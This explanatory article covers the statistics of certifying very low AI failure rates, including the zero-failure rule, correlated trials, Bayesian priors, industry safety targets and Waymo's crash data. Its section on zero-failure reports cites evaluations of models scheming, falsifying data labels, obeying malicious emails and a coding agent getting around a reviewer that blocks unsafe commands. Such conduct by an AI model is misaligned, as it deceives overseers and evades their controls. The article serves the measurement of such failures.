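# Certifying very low failure rates of AI systems by statistical estimation

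## What does it mean to say that an AI system fails less than one time in a million?

The failure rate of an AI system is the probability that one use of the system ends in a failure. Engineers worked with such rates long before language models existed. The US aviation regulator began to attach probabilities to system failures in 1982, and in the 1990s British engineers ran long statistical tests on the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. Developers of AI systems now have their own reasons to quote a low failure rate, such as one in a million (10⁻⁶). A low rate helps to sell a product, a buyer may want it in the contract, and a funder could offer a prize to the first developer to reach it.

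A coding assistant is a language model that writes programs on request. Suppose its developer claims that it fails less than one time in a million when asked for a password check, the code that decides whether a person may log in. Nobody can test this claim until the developer specifies the version of the system, what counts as a trial, what counts as a failure, the input distribution and the confidence level.

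### What the developer has to add

A failure rate belongs to one version of a system. For the assistant, the version includes the model's weights (the numbers set by training), the standing instructions that the company puts before every user's message, the sampling settings, and any filter that screens the answers. Companies change these often. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) names six models that have powered OpenAI's chatbot since its launch, and also mentions occasional updates to the weights and standing instructions. A repair can introduce a new fault, so Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, recommends the conservative course of treating a repaired program as a new one and counting only the failure-free running since the last fix. If testers find an insecure password check and the developer retrains the model to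 prevent it, the earlier runs measure the failure rate of the old model, which the developer no longer sells.

A trial is one unit of use that either fails or doesn't, such as an answer, a conversation, an agent's task, a mile driven, or an hour of operation. If a typical conversation with the assistant contains ten requests, one failure per million requests is roughly one per 100,000 conversations, so a seller can quote whichever rate sounds better. In the password check, a trial is one request and its answer.

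Someone also has to decide what counts as a failure. The assistant's code might keep passwords in readable form or let in anyone who types a certain string into the name field. It might also scramble passwords with an outdated method that attackers can undo, which some reviewers would fail and others would pass. The cut-off matters just as much when a program does the judging. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses an automatic judge that gives each answer one of five scores from 0 to 1, and counts an answer as harmful if it scores 0.75 or more. A cut-off of 0.5 could raise the measured rate for the same answers but not lower it. An assistant that refuses every request never writes an insecure password check, so a buyer who wants working code has to count refusals as failures or set a separate limit on them. The judge, human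 or program, must also be accurate. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) requires that testers catch every failure and raise no false alarms.

A failure rate is defined relative to an input distribution, which specifies how often each possible input occurs. For software that responds to separate demands, Ladkin and Littlewood define the probability of failure on demand as the probability that the program gives an incorrect output for an input drawn at random from this distribution. Requests for a password check, for example, vary. A student wants a toy login page, a contractor pastes in two thousand lines of old code and asks for a login to be added, and a third person writes "keep it simple, plain text is fine". Requests like the third make the failure more likely, so a test with few of them may underestimate the failure rate in real use.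 Littlewood notes that people speak loosely of a product's reliability when they mean its reliability in a particular environment, and that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another.

### An estimate and an upper bound

The claim includes a confidence level because a finite test can only estimate the failure rate. Suppose the developer runs four million requests and reviewers find two insecure password checks. The estimated failure rate is two divided by four million, or 0.5 per million, which is half the target. But luck could explain that result. A system with a true failure rate of one per million would produce four failures on average in such a test, and two or fewer about 24% of the time.

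An upper confidence bound allows for this. The tester computes it from the results with a method whose bounds would fall below the true failure rate in at most a stated share of repeated tests, often 5%. For two failures in four million trials, the 95% bound is about 1.6 per million. The developer may therefore report an estimate of 0.5 per million, but may not claim a rate below one per million at 95% confidence. A test of one million requests without a failure would not support that claim either, because its estimate is zero but its bound is about three per million. Lowering the bound to one per million takes about three million requests without a failure.

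At 95% confidence, the bound just described limits one kind of mistake for a buyer. Among systems whose true failure rate is one in a million or worse, at most one in twenty would pass the test by luck. Ladkin and Littlewood explain 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software meets the condition, which is a common reading. Strictly speaking, though, a probability about the failure rate requires some belief about that rate before the test, and the bound uses none.

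The developer can now write the claim out in full:

> Version 4.2 of the assistant, with its released weights, instructions, filters and sampling settings, returns an insecure password check in fewer than one in a million requests, at 95% confidence. A trial is one request and its answer. The requests are a random sample of those that customers sent for login code in September 2026. An answer fails if two security reviewers find any defect from the published checklist in it. Refusals have a separate limit.

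That is much longer than "fails less than one time in a million", and a seller and a buyer could disagree about any of its clauses.

### Two sources of chance

This claim involves chance in both the requests that arrive and the answers the model produces for them. Classical software testing deals mostly with chance in the requests. Ladkin and Littlewood restrict their mathematics to programs whose output depends only on the input, so a program that fails on some input will fail on it every time. Littlewood points out that probability is still necessary because nobody knows when the next input that causes a failure will arrive.

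A language model usually adds the second kind. It writes an answer piece by piece, drawing each piece at random from a list of weighted options, and so the same request can yield sound code on Monday and insecure code on Tuesday. Write D(x) for the share of requests that are x, and q(x) for the probability that the answer to x fails. The failure rate p is the average of q over the requests:

p = Σ D(x) · q(x)

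Very different systems can have the same value of p. Suppose one assistant always fails on one request in a million and never on the rest, while another has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on every request. Both have a failure rate of 10⁻⁶. A user who sends the first assistant a request it fails on gets insecure code however often he retries, and if a popular tutorial spreads that wording, the failure rate rises as more readers use it. The second assistant's failure rate is the same for any wording, so a tester could estimate it by sending one request repeatedly. The same test on the first assistant would almost certainly find no failures.

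Real models lie in between. Angell and colleagues report that for some harmful requests a harmful answer appears only after 10,000 samples or more. They estimate q(x) separately for each request. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, also hold the input fixed and study only the randomness in the model's output. Each such estimate is a failure rate for one prompt. To estimate the assistant's failure rate in use, the developer still has to average over the requests that customers send.

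### From a rate to a number of failures

If a system fails with probability p in each of k independent trials, the probability of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^k

and the expected number of failures is kp. With p at one in a million, a thousand trials carry a 0.1% chance of at least one failure, a million trials 63%, and three million 95%. The two quantities are easy to mix up. In a footnote on a model that answers a million queries a day at this rate, Angell and colleagues treat them as equal. They nearly are while kp is far below one, but at a million queries the expected number is 1 and the chance of at least one failure is still only 63%.

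A large chatbot is far beyond that point. In late June 2025, users on ChatGPT's consumer plans sent 2,627 million messages a day, by the count of Chatterji and colleagues. One failure per million messages would have meant about 2,600 failures a day, and a day without any would have been practically impossible. The volume has probably grown since. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* puts the number of weekly users at 1.2 billion by late September 2026, up from 700 million in July 2025, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users send 50% more messages a day six months after they sign up. Scaling by the number of users alone gives a rough guess of 4.5 billion messages a day, or 4,500 failures.

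Requests for a password check make up a much smaller share of messages. Chatterji and colleagues found that 4.2% of messages concerned programming, or about 110 million a day at the June 2025 volume. Suppose that one in a thousand of those asked for a password check. At a failure rate of one in a million, we would expect 0.11 insecure checks a day, or about 40 a year, and the chance of at least one on any given day would be about 10%.

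Expected harm is the number of failures multiplied by the average loss per failure. If an insecure password check costs its victims $10,000 on average (an invented figure), 40 of them a year cost $400,000, or one cent per request. Most buyers would accept that. At the same failure rate, a failure that costs a billion dollars would bring the expected cost to $1,000 per request, which would make the system too expensive to use.

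The expected number of failures is kp whether or not the trials are independent, but the formula for the probability of at least one failure requires independence, and a chatbot's trials may not be independent. When thousands of people paste in the same faulty template, for example, failures cluster. More days then pass without a failure than the formula predicts, and the days with failures have more of them on average.

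Agents increase the chances of failure further because they work through a task in many steps, running code and using other software as they go. If each step has a one in a million chance of failing, a task of a thousand steps fails about one time in a thousand. To get the failure rate for the whole task down to one in a million, the developer needs a rate of roughly one in a billion per step. A coding agent that builds an entire website may write the login code, rewrite it after a failed test and change it again while fixing something else, with no person reading the versions in between. Yang and colleagues worry about runs in which a single mistake does irreversible damage, such as deleting a company's live database or leaking sensitive data. They also think more than a billion people could come to run agents continuously, in which case even a failure rate of one in a billion would produce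 many failures.

### How one in a million compares with other industries

Aviation has the best-known target. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires that any "catastrophic" failure condition, meaning one that would kill two or more people and usually destroy the aircraft, be "extremely improbable". The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines this as an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour, so low that nobody expects the event during the whole operating life of all aircraft of that type. For industrial equipment, the main reference is IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. It sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), with one scale for functions that act on demand, like an emergency shutdown, and another for functions that run continuously. Ladkin and Littlewood reproduce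 the standard's upper limits from the 2010 edition.

| Level | Upper limit per demand | Upper limit per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ |
| FAA "remote" (major failures) | none | about 10⁻⁵ |
| FAA "extremely remote" (hazardous failures) | none | about 10⁻⁷ |
| FAA "extremely improbable" (catastrophic failures) | none | about 10⁻⁹ |

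Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* gives each safety integrity level (SIL) a tenfold range of failure probabilities, with a lower limit for SIL 4 of 10⁻⁵ per demand or 10⁻⁹ per hour. According to Littlewood, the protection software at Sizewell B had to have a failure probability of no more than 10⁻³ per demand.

The coding assistant's failure rate of 10⁻⁶ can't be compared directly with a nuclear reactor's in this table, because the units differ. Read as a rate per demand, one in a million is ten times stricter than the far end of SIL 4. But a programmer who sends the assistant 60 requests for login code in an hour faces a failure rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is too high even for SIL 1. The hourly scale is fairer here, since IEC 61508 keeps the per-demand scale for functions that are needed at most once a year. The failures also differ in severity, since an insecure password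 check leads to a nuisance or an expensive breach, but seldom a crash.

The aviation figure is also one share of an overall limit. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from a goal of less than one accident caused by aircraft systems per ten million flight hours, and assumes that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. Dividing the goal by 100 gives a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each condition. Similarly, if the assistant's code can contain 100 kinds of dangerous defect, and each appears once per million answers, up to one answer in 10,000 is dangerous.

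To establish a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, aircraft makers analyze the design rather than flying a billion hours and counting failures. The FAA expects them to show that no single failure can be catastrophic, and then to calculate how improbable it is that several failures coincide. Because this analysis is itself uncertain, the FAA generally considers a calculation alone too little evidence that a failure is extremely improbable. It also wants engineering judgment and a justification of every assumption.

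## How many trials would plain testing need?

The most direct way to check a failure rate is plain sampling, in which a tester draws inputs from the input distribution, runs the system on each one and counts the failures. This method needs no theory of how the system works. About 300 trials are enough to support a claim of less than one failure in 100, but a claim of less than one in a million takes about three million trials, as with the coding assistant.

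### The zero-failure rule

If a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, it gets through all of them with probability (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence, the tester picks n so that a system with a failure rate of exactly p would pass only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3, and for small p the denominator is very close to −p, so

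n ≈ 3/p

A system with a failure rate above p is even less likely to pass, so the same n rules out those rates too. For a failure rate of one in a million, the exact n is 2,995,731 trials.

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% requires only about 50% more trials. The 3 becomes 4.6, so Littlewood asks for about 4,600 failure-free demands to support a failure rate of 10⁻³ and 46,000 to support 10⁻⁴. Engineers ran the longer kind of test on the Sizewell B protection software.

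Even a good system may fail once through bad luck, so a tester can decide in advance to allow a failure or two and run a longer test. With one failure allowed, the system passes if it fails once or never. Writing λ for np, the expected number of failures, the condition for small p becomes

e^(−λ) · (1 + λ) = 0.05

The solution is λ ≈ 4.7, so the test needs 4.7/p trials, or 4.7 million for a failure rate of one in a million. Allowing two failures raises the number to 6.3/p. The tester has to fix the number of allowed failures beforehand, because extending the test after each failure gives a bad system extra chances to pass.

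The standard upper bound on the failure rate, given k failures in n trials, is Clopper and Pearson's (1934). It is the rate at which the probability of k or fewer failures is exactly 5%. With no failures, it equals 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n. The textbook shortcut, which adds a multiple of the standard error to the estimated rate, becomes unreliable when failures are rare. If a test produces no failures, the estimate and its standard error are both zero, so the shortcut gives an upper bound of zero however short the test was.

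A buyer who only wants to know that the failure rate is below one in a million needs just an upper bound, but an insurer who has to set a premium needs an estimate of the rate itself, which takes far more trials. With n trials and a failure rate of p, the relative standard error of the estimate is about 1/√(np). Reducing it to 10% takes about 100 failures, or 100 million trials at a rate of one in a million. The estimate would still be off by more than 10% in about a third of tests. Keeping it within 10% in 95% of tests would take about 384 million trials.

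### What the trials cost

The prices in this table are illustrative. One cent might pay for a short answer that a program checks, and $10 for a long agent task or a few minutes of an expert's time. The costs are for the failure-free test.

| Failure rate | Failure-free trials for 95% confidence | Trials to measure the rate to 10% | Cost at 1 cent a trial | Cost at $10 a trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
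| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10,000 | $3 | $3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 100,000 | $30 | $30,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1 million | $300 | $300,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 10 million | $3,000 | $3 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 100 million | $30,000 | $30 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 1 billion | $300,000 | $300 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 10 billion | $3 million | $3 billion |
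| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 100 billion | $30 million | $30 billion |

If each trial cost a cent, a developer could easily afford to test a claim of one failure in a million, and a large company could afford to test one in a billion. At $10 a trial, even a claim of one in 100,000 would be expensive to test. Judging the answers probably accounts for most of the difference in cost. The claim about the coding assistant requires two security reviewers to examine each password check. If each reviewer spends five minutes on an answer, three million answers take 500,000 hours, or 250 people working full time for a year. In practice, a program or another model would have to do most of the judging.

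### Trials that fail together

The zero-failure rule assumes independent trials. Testers often break that assumption by sending each prompt many times, because realistic prompts are harder to collect than answers. Suppose the assistant's developer has 30,000 customer requests for a password check and samples 100 answers to each. That makes three million trials, but if one answer to a request fails, the other 99 are more likely to fail too.

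The within-prompt correlation ρ measures this tendency. It is 0 if answers to the same request fail independently, and 1 if they always fail or pass together. With m answers per request, n trials carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For m = 100 and ρ = 0.5 the divisor is 50.5, so the three million trials are worth about 59,000. If none of them fails, the upper bound is one in 20,000.

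Suppose that two requests in a million make the assistant fail half the time, and that it never fails on the others. Its failure rate is then one in a million, and the correlation ρ is 0.5. A test that takes a hundred answers to each of 30,000 requests would almost certainly expose the problem if it included one of the bad requests. But it has only a 6% chance of including one, so the assistant would pass 94% of the time. In a test with three million separately drawn requests, it would pass about 5% of the time.

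When each request gets 100 answers, even a correlation of ρ = 0.01 between answers to the same request halves the effective sample size. Drawing a new request for every trial avoids this problem. A popular chatbot receives enough requests to make this feasible. If one programming message in a thousand asks for a password check, as assumed earlier, ChatGPT's users sent about 110,000 such requests a day in June 2025. At that rate, collecting three million would take about four weeks.

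### Why a changed model restarts the count

A repaired model counts as a new one, so testing has to start over after each repair. If the assistant writes its first insecure password check after 2.9 million trials and the developer retrains it, all three million trials have to be run again, not just the remaining 100,000. Littlewood points out that there is no limit to how much a bad repair can increase the failure rate, and that earlier test results contain no information about the repair's effect.

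After some changes, the earlier trials still count. If the developer only adds a filter that replaces suspicious answers with a refusal, the filter cannot make a secure answer insecure, so the old bound on insecure answers still holds for the same requests. The developer would need a new test for the limit on refusals.

Fixing faults one by one also brings smaller and smaller gains, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Littlewood cites a study of large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of running. In a command and control system he analyzes, increasing the total testing time nearly twelvefold, with repairs along the way, raised the mean time between failures less than fourfold.

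### Can anyone test life-critical software this way?

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, is the best-known argument that plain testing would take too long. It considers systems such as flight controls, which may be required to have a failure probability of no more than 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement runs for an average of ten billion hours before it fails, so testing one copy would take more than 1.1 million years on average to produce a single failure. Testing ten copies at once would take about 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 copies would take 114 years. Fault-tolerant computers were so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies, and a single failure would still give a very imprecise estimate of the failure rate.

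Butler and Finelli then asked whether developers could avoid restarting the count by using a reliability growth model. Such a model fits a curve to the failure rates of successive versions of a program and extrapolates to the latest one. For each of six programs, they fitted a curve to experimental data and calculated how many faults the developers would have to remove before the predicted rate was low enough. The first program would need 23 faults removed, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the other five, finding the last fault alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

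Butler and Finelli's argument depends on how often the software receives an input. A flight controller that handles ten inputs per second receives 360,000 in ten hours, so a mission failure probability of 10⁻⁹ requires a failure probability below 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. They acknowledge that systems with less frequent inputs are easier to test. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time to the first failure falls from 1.14 million years at ten inputs per second to about 32 years at one input per hour, and to 16 days at one input per month. They set these slower systems aside because they usually aren't real-time systems and tend to take longer to process each input. Checking whether each output is correct can also take longer than producing it.

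Rob Ashmore, of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, considered the easier cases in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014). He notes that 4.61 million passed tests support a failure rate of one in a million at 99% confidence. His team had built an automated test system for a control algorithm already in use, and it ran 320 tests per second on each processor core. A 32-core computer could therefore run 4.61 million tests in under eight minutes. The same computer could also test every possible input of a small program, such as one that takes three 8-bit integers and three yes-or-no flags. Checking the answers took most of the time, since the algorithm alone could run about a million cases per second per core.

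The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Ashmore accepts that real-time software would need millions of hours of testing, which he considers barely plausible, and he also counts software whose internal state the tester can't see as a hard case. His rate of one in a million per input is hundreds of millions of times less strict than the flight controller's.

A chatbot that answers separate requests is closer to Ashmore's examples. The developer can run thousands of identical copies at once. If each answer takes ten seconds, 1,000 copies produce three million answers in about eight hours. Agents are slower, and three million four-hour tasks would keep 10,000 copies busy for 50 days. Neither system can be tested on every input, because a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 pieces of text has 10¹⁵ possible prompts that are only three pieces long.

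Bayesian methods can reduce the number of trials by combining the test results with earlier evidence, but how much they reduce it depends on how good that evidence is.

### How many miles must a self-driving car drive?

Developers have come closest to running such a test in the real world with self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the zero-failure rule to deaths on American roads. Human drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. Measuring a rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12 years to cover the first distance and 400 to cover the second.

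Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has nearly covered the first of these distances. It had 7.1 million driverless miles to analyze in 2023, according to techyes' *Waymo driverless million mile safety compare human* (2023). Waymo reported in September that it had more than 270 million by the end of June 2026. The company compares its crashes, regardless of who was at fault, with those expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The crash counts for Waymo and for human drivers follow from the reductions given on Waymo's safety page and in its September post. The figure for deaths assumes roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, the human average that techyes gives.

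| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | about 1,025 | about 185 | 82% |
| Crash in which an airbag deployed | about 435 | about 78 | 82% |
| Crash with a serious or fatal injury | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Fatal crash | about 2.7 | no separate figure | unknown |

There is plenty of data on Waymo crashes involving injuries or airbag deployments. The data on serious injuries are enough to compare Waymo with human drivers, but not to measure Waymo's own rate precisely. Waymo had three serious-injury crashes in 271 million miles, which gives an upper confidence bound of about 2.9 per 100 million miles. The rate for human drivers is about 21, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

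There isn't enough data on deaths. Even if Waymo had had no fatal crashes, human drivers would match that record over the same distance about 7% of the time, which narrowly misses 95% confidence. One fatal crash would raise the required distance from 300 million to about 470 million miles. Waymo added roughly 50 million miles between March and June 2026, so it has probably passed 300 million. At that pace, 8.8 billion miles would take more than 40 years. The human average is also a rough comparison, because it covers all American roads, while Waymo's analysis covers only surface streets in five metropolitan areas.

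The totals combine cities that differ widely. Waymo had driven about 5.4 million miles in Atlanta by March 2026. According to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.2 serious crashes over that distance. They would have a 30% chance of having none, so even a perfect record there would be weak evidence about serious injuries. Quartz (2026) reports a related objection from analysts, that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped beforehand.

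The restart rule is a problem here too, because Waymo changed the software during the several years it spent collecting these miles, so the crash rate is an average over many versions. In July 2026 it was also testing its sixth-generation driving system in a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist on board. Under a strict application of Littlewood's rule, only the miles driven since the latest change would count. Waymo's record is good evidence that the company builds safe cars, but it doesn't strictly bound the failure rate of the version now on the road.

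### What does a report of zero failures mean?

AI developers often report that a model never misbehaved in a test. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, object that "zero is not a rate". One of the published results they cite comes from a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues, who trained OpenAI's o4-mini model against scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals. The trained model showed no misgrading in 2,800 rollouts. By the zero-failure rule, its true rate could still be as high as 0.11%, or 1,100 failures in a million rollouts.

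In another of their examples, OpenAI applied a deception monitor to its o1 model's answers to 100,000 synthetic prompts for the model's system card (the safety report published with a new model). The monitor flagged 0.17% of the answers, or about 170, which is enough to estimate the rate of flags to within about 8% if the trials were independent.

Their third example is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). One of its tests concerns Auto-review, a second model that blocks unsafe commands from a coding agent. Each rollout begins just after a block, and the agent fails if it retries a similar command or tries to get around the reviewer. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 5% of rollouts and GPT-6 Astra in none. The card's description of this test doesn't state the number of rollouts, so readers can only guess at a bound for Astra. OpenAI reports that Sol exploited gaps in the reviewer's setup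 in 0.3% of cases, and a share that rounds to 0.3% requires at least 286 rollouts. If Astra had at least as many, its bound is about 1% or lower.

For other tests, the card gives the number of trials. The bounds below assume that those trials were independent.

| Test of GPT-6 Astra | Trials | Failures | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated coding work at OpenAI, most severe level of misbehavior | 54,218 tasks | 0 | 0.0055% |
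| Falsifying data labels, with the harm explained in the prompt | 20,000 runs | 0 | 0.015% |
| Falsifying data labels, without the explanation | 10,000 runs | 17 | 0.25% |
| Obeying a malicious email that an attacking model keeps refining | 2,638 attempts | 0 | 0.11% |
| Following misleading hints | 151 tasks | 0 | 2.0% |

The card gives the last result as a misalignment rate of 0.00%. The two decimal places are misleading, because with a true rate of 1% there would be more than a one-in-five chance of seeing no failures in 151 tasks.

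The falsified-label tests run by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, are much more informative because they compare two conditions. At the rate seen without the explanation, 20,000 runs would have produced about 34 falsifications. Zero would almost never occur by chance when about 34 are expected, so the explanation very probably made a difference.

Some of these trials were not independent, because the 2,638 attempts belong to 100 chains in which the attacking model used feedback from one email to improve the next. In a related test, OpenAI gave an agent 500 emails in each of 100 rollouts. Of these emails, 16,600 were malicious, and OpenAI recorded no successful attack. The upper bound is 0.018% if every malicious email counts as an independent trial, but 3% if the emails within a rollout succeed or fail together, because there are then only 100 trials. The right figure is between these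 two, and the card doesn't contain the data needed to find it.

Observing zero failures is also of little use for comparing two models that both fail rarely. Reichherzer and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to compare secret tokens safely, and wanted to know whether it now wrote the insecure version of the code less often. Two thousand rollouts each from the model before and after training typically contain no failures. They needed a few hundred thousand rollouts in total to show by plain sampling that the trained model failed less often. They then developed a method that needs far fewer labeled rollouts.

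In September 2026 OpenAI added a warning to the Astra card that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. Even within the tested setting, the largest failure-free test in the table, with 54,218 tasks, would need 55 times as many tasks to support a claimed failure rate of one in a million.

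## Can earlier evidence or independent safeguards reduce the number of trials?

Showing by testing alone that a system fails at most once in a million trials takes three million failure-free trials, because the test uses no other knowledge of the system. Developers usually know how earlier versions performed, and they may have checked parts of the system line by line. They can also put a second safeguard behind the model and hope that two failure rates of one in a thousand multiply to one in a million. Using earlier evidence or adding a safeguard can reduce the number of trials, but each relies on an assumption that may be as hard to check as the original claim.

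### What a prior adds when there is no evidence behind it

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes an assessor's beliefs about the failure rate before the test. After n failure-free trials, the assessor multiplies the prior at each failure rate p by (1 − p)^n, the chance of passing them all, and rescales the result so that the total probability is one. The resulting distribution, called the posterior, assigns much less probability to high failure rates than the prior did.

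Suppose the assessor considers every rate between 0 and 1 equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. The posterior density is then (n + 1)(1 − p)^n, and the probability that the next m trials also pass is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^m · (n + 1)(1 − p)^n dp = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

When m equals n, this is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), slightly more than one half. A coding assistant that has passed a million trials without failure therefore has about an even chance of passing the next million. To have a 95% chance of passing the next million, it would need to have already passed 19 million trials without failure.

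Littlewood and Strigini stressed this result in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If an aircraft type will fly 100 million hours in its lifetime, an assessor with a uniform prior needs to see 100 million failure-free hours before giving it an even chance of flying its lifetime without failure. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, summarize the conclusion that some systems need such high reliability that demonstrating it by failure-free testing alone would take an infeasible amount of time. Other kinds of verification may let an assessor confirm higher reliability, but Zhao and colleagues still considered it an open question how to combine them rigorously with test results.

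The uniform prior requires only one fewer trial than the zero-failure rule. It also isn't neutral, because it assigns a 50% probability to the assistant failing on more than half of all requests and a one-in-a-million probability to it meeting its target. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts more weight on very low and very high failure rates and requires only about 1.9 million failure-free trials. Switching from the uniform prior to the Jeffreys prior therefore removes about a million trials without adding any evidence about the assistant.

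### Taking the least favorable prior

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a belief he can defend, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is at most one in 10 million", instead of choosing a full prior distribution. Infinitely many priors fit that belief, and the method uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, examined whether an argument from the licensing of the Sizewell B reactor could be made sound. Some experts were reasonably confident that its protection software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. To be safe, they would claim only one in 1,000 and then treat that figure as certain. Without test results, this step is rarely justified. In the worst case, software that doesn't meet the stronger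 claim fails on every demand, so the assessor would have to be 99.91% sure of the stronger claim to justify the weaker one. A little failure-free testing helps a lot because it rules out software that always fails. An assessor who is 99% sure of a rate below 0.0005 must allow for a 1.05% chance of failure on the next demand, but after 50 failure-free demands this falls to 0.057%.

Zhao and colleagues solved the version of the problem that applies to an upper bound. Let θ be the assessor's prior confidence that the failure rate is at most ε, let p be the rate he wants to claim, and let c be the confidence he wants to reach. If no trial fails, the worst prior places θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p, where the failure rate is barely unacceptable and hardest to detect. Solving for the number of trials gives

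n ≈ ln[ c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ) ] / (p − ε)

The formula is easier to follow in terms of odds. An assessor who is 90% sure that the assistant's failure rate is at most one in 10 million starts with odds of 9 to 1. To be 95% sure that the rate is at most one in a million, he needs odds of 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply his odds by about 2.1. Each failure-free trial multiplies them by roughly 1 + 9 × 10⁻⁷, so about 830,000 trials are enough. An assessor who starts out 50% sure has to multiply his odds by 19, which takes about 3.3 million trials.

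| Prior confidence in a rate of at most 1 in 10 million | Failure-free trials to be 95% sure of 1 in a million |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 million |
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 56% | 3.0 million |
| 70% | 2.3 million |
| 90% | 830,000 |
| 95% | none |

An assessor who starts out less than about 56% sure needs more trials than the plain test requires. This can happen because 95% confidence means something different in each case. The number of trials depends heavily on the prior, and an assessor who starts out 95% sure, as in the last row, doesn't need to run any.

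The assessor also can't claim a rate below one in 10 million, however many trials pass, because he hasn't specified how his belief is distributed below that figure. For claims just above it, the method can require more trials than the plain test. To claim a rate of 1.2 in 10 million, the assessor who starts at 90% needs 37 million trials, while the plain test needs 25 million.

A single failure increases the number of trials needed far more than in a plain test. Zhao and colleagues assume that no vehicle can have a failure rate below 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, since a tire or an engine can always fail. If the same limit applies to the assistant, one insecure password check raises the requirement from 830,000 trials to about 21 million, compared with 4.7 million for a plain test that allows one failure. The worst prior now places the favorable 90% of the probability at a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁵, where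 a failure would be almost impossible, so the failure is overwhelming evidence that the system is bad.

With less prior information, an assessor may be unable to make up for a single failure with any amount of failure-free running, as *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows for some prior statements. Even when nothing fails, the assessor may need many more demands. With a full uniform prior, 4,602 failure-free demands give about a 99% chance that the next 46 will succeed. In one of the paper's examples, an assessor who asserts only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of the failure rate needs 46,861 failure-free demands for the same confidence.

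All these numbers depend on the assumption that trials are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops that assumption and finds that, when the prior evidence is weak, more failure-free runs can eventually lower a conservative assessor's confidence. A long failure-free record may reflect a reliable system, or runs so similar that the later ones test nothing new.

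### What could justify such a prior for a neural network?

Earlier evidence can greatly reduce the amount of road testing needed. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it matches human drivers. Zhao and colleagues find that 69 million are enough for an assessor who is already 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, but an assessor who is only 10% sure of this needs 476 million.

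Zhao and colleagues base that 90% on a simple safety subsystem, such as a monitor that stops the vehicle when something goes wrong, rather than on the neural networks that drive the car, because engineers can't yet prove such networks correct. Engineers can verify the simpler subsystem by conventional means, especially if it uses no machine learning. Historical records of similar subsystems that passed the same verification would then show what share turned out to be free of safety faults after long use, and that share would be the prior. Failure-free driving in simulation could raise it.

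Bishop and colleagues similarly distinguish between saying that a system is so simple and so thoroughly verified that its designers may have got it completely right, and saying that a system is too complex to be correct but probably fails extremely rarely. They think experts would be more comfortable saying the first, but a language model is clearly the second kind of system.

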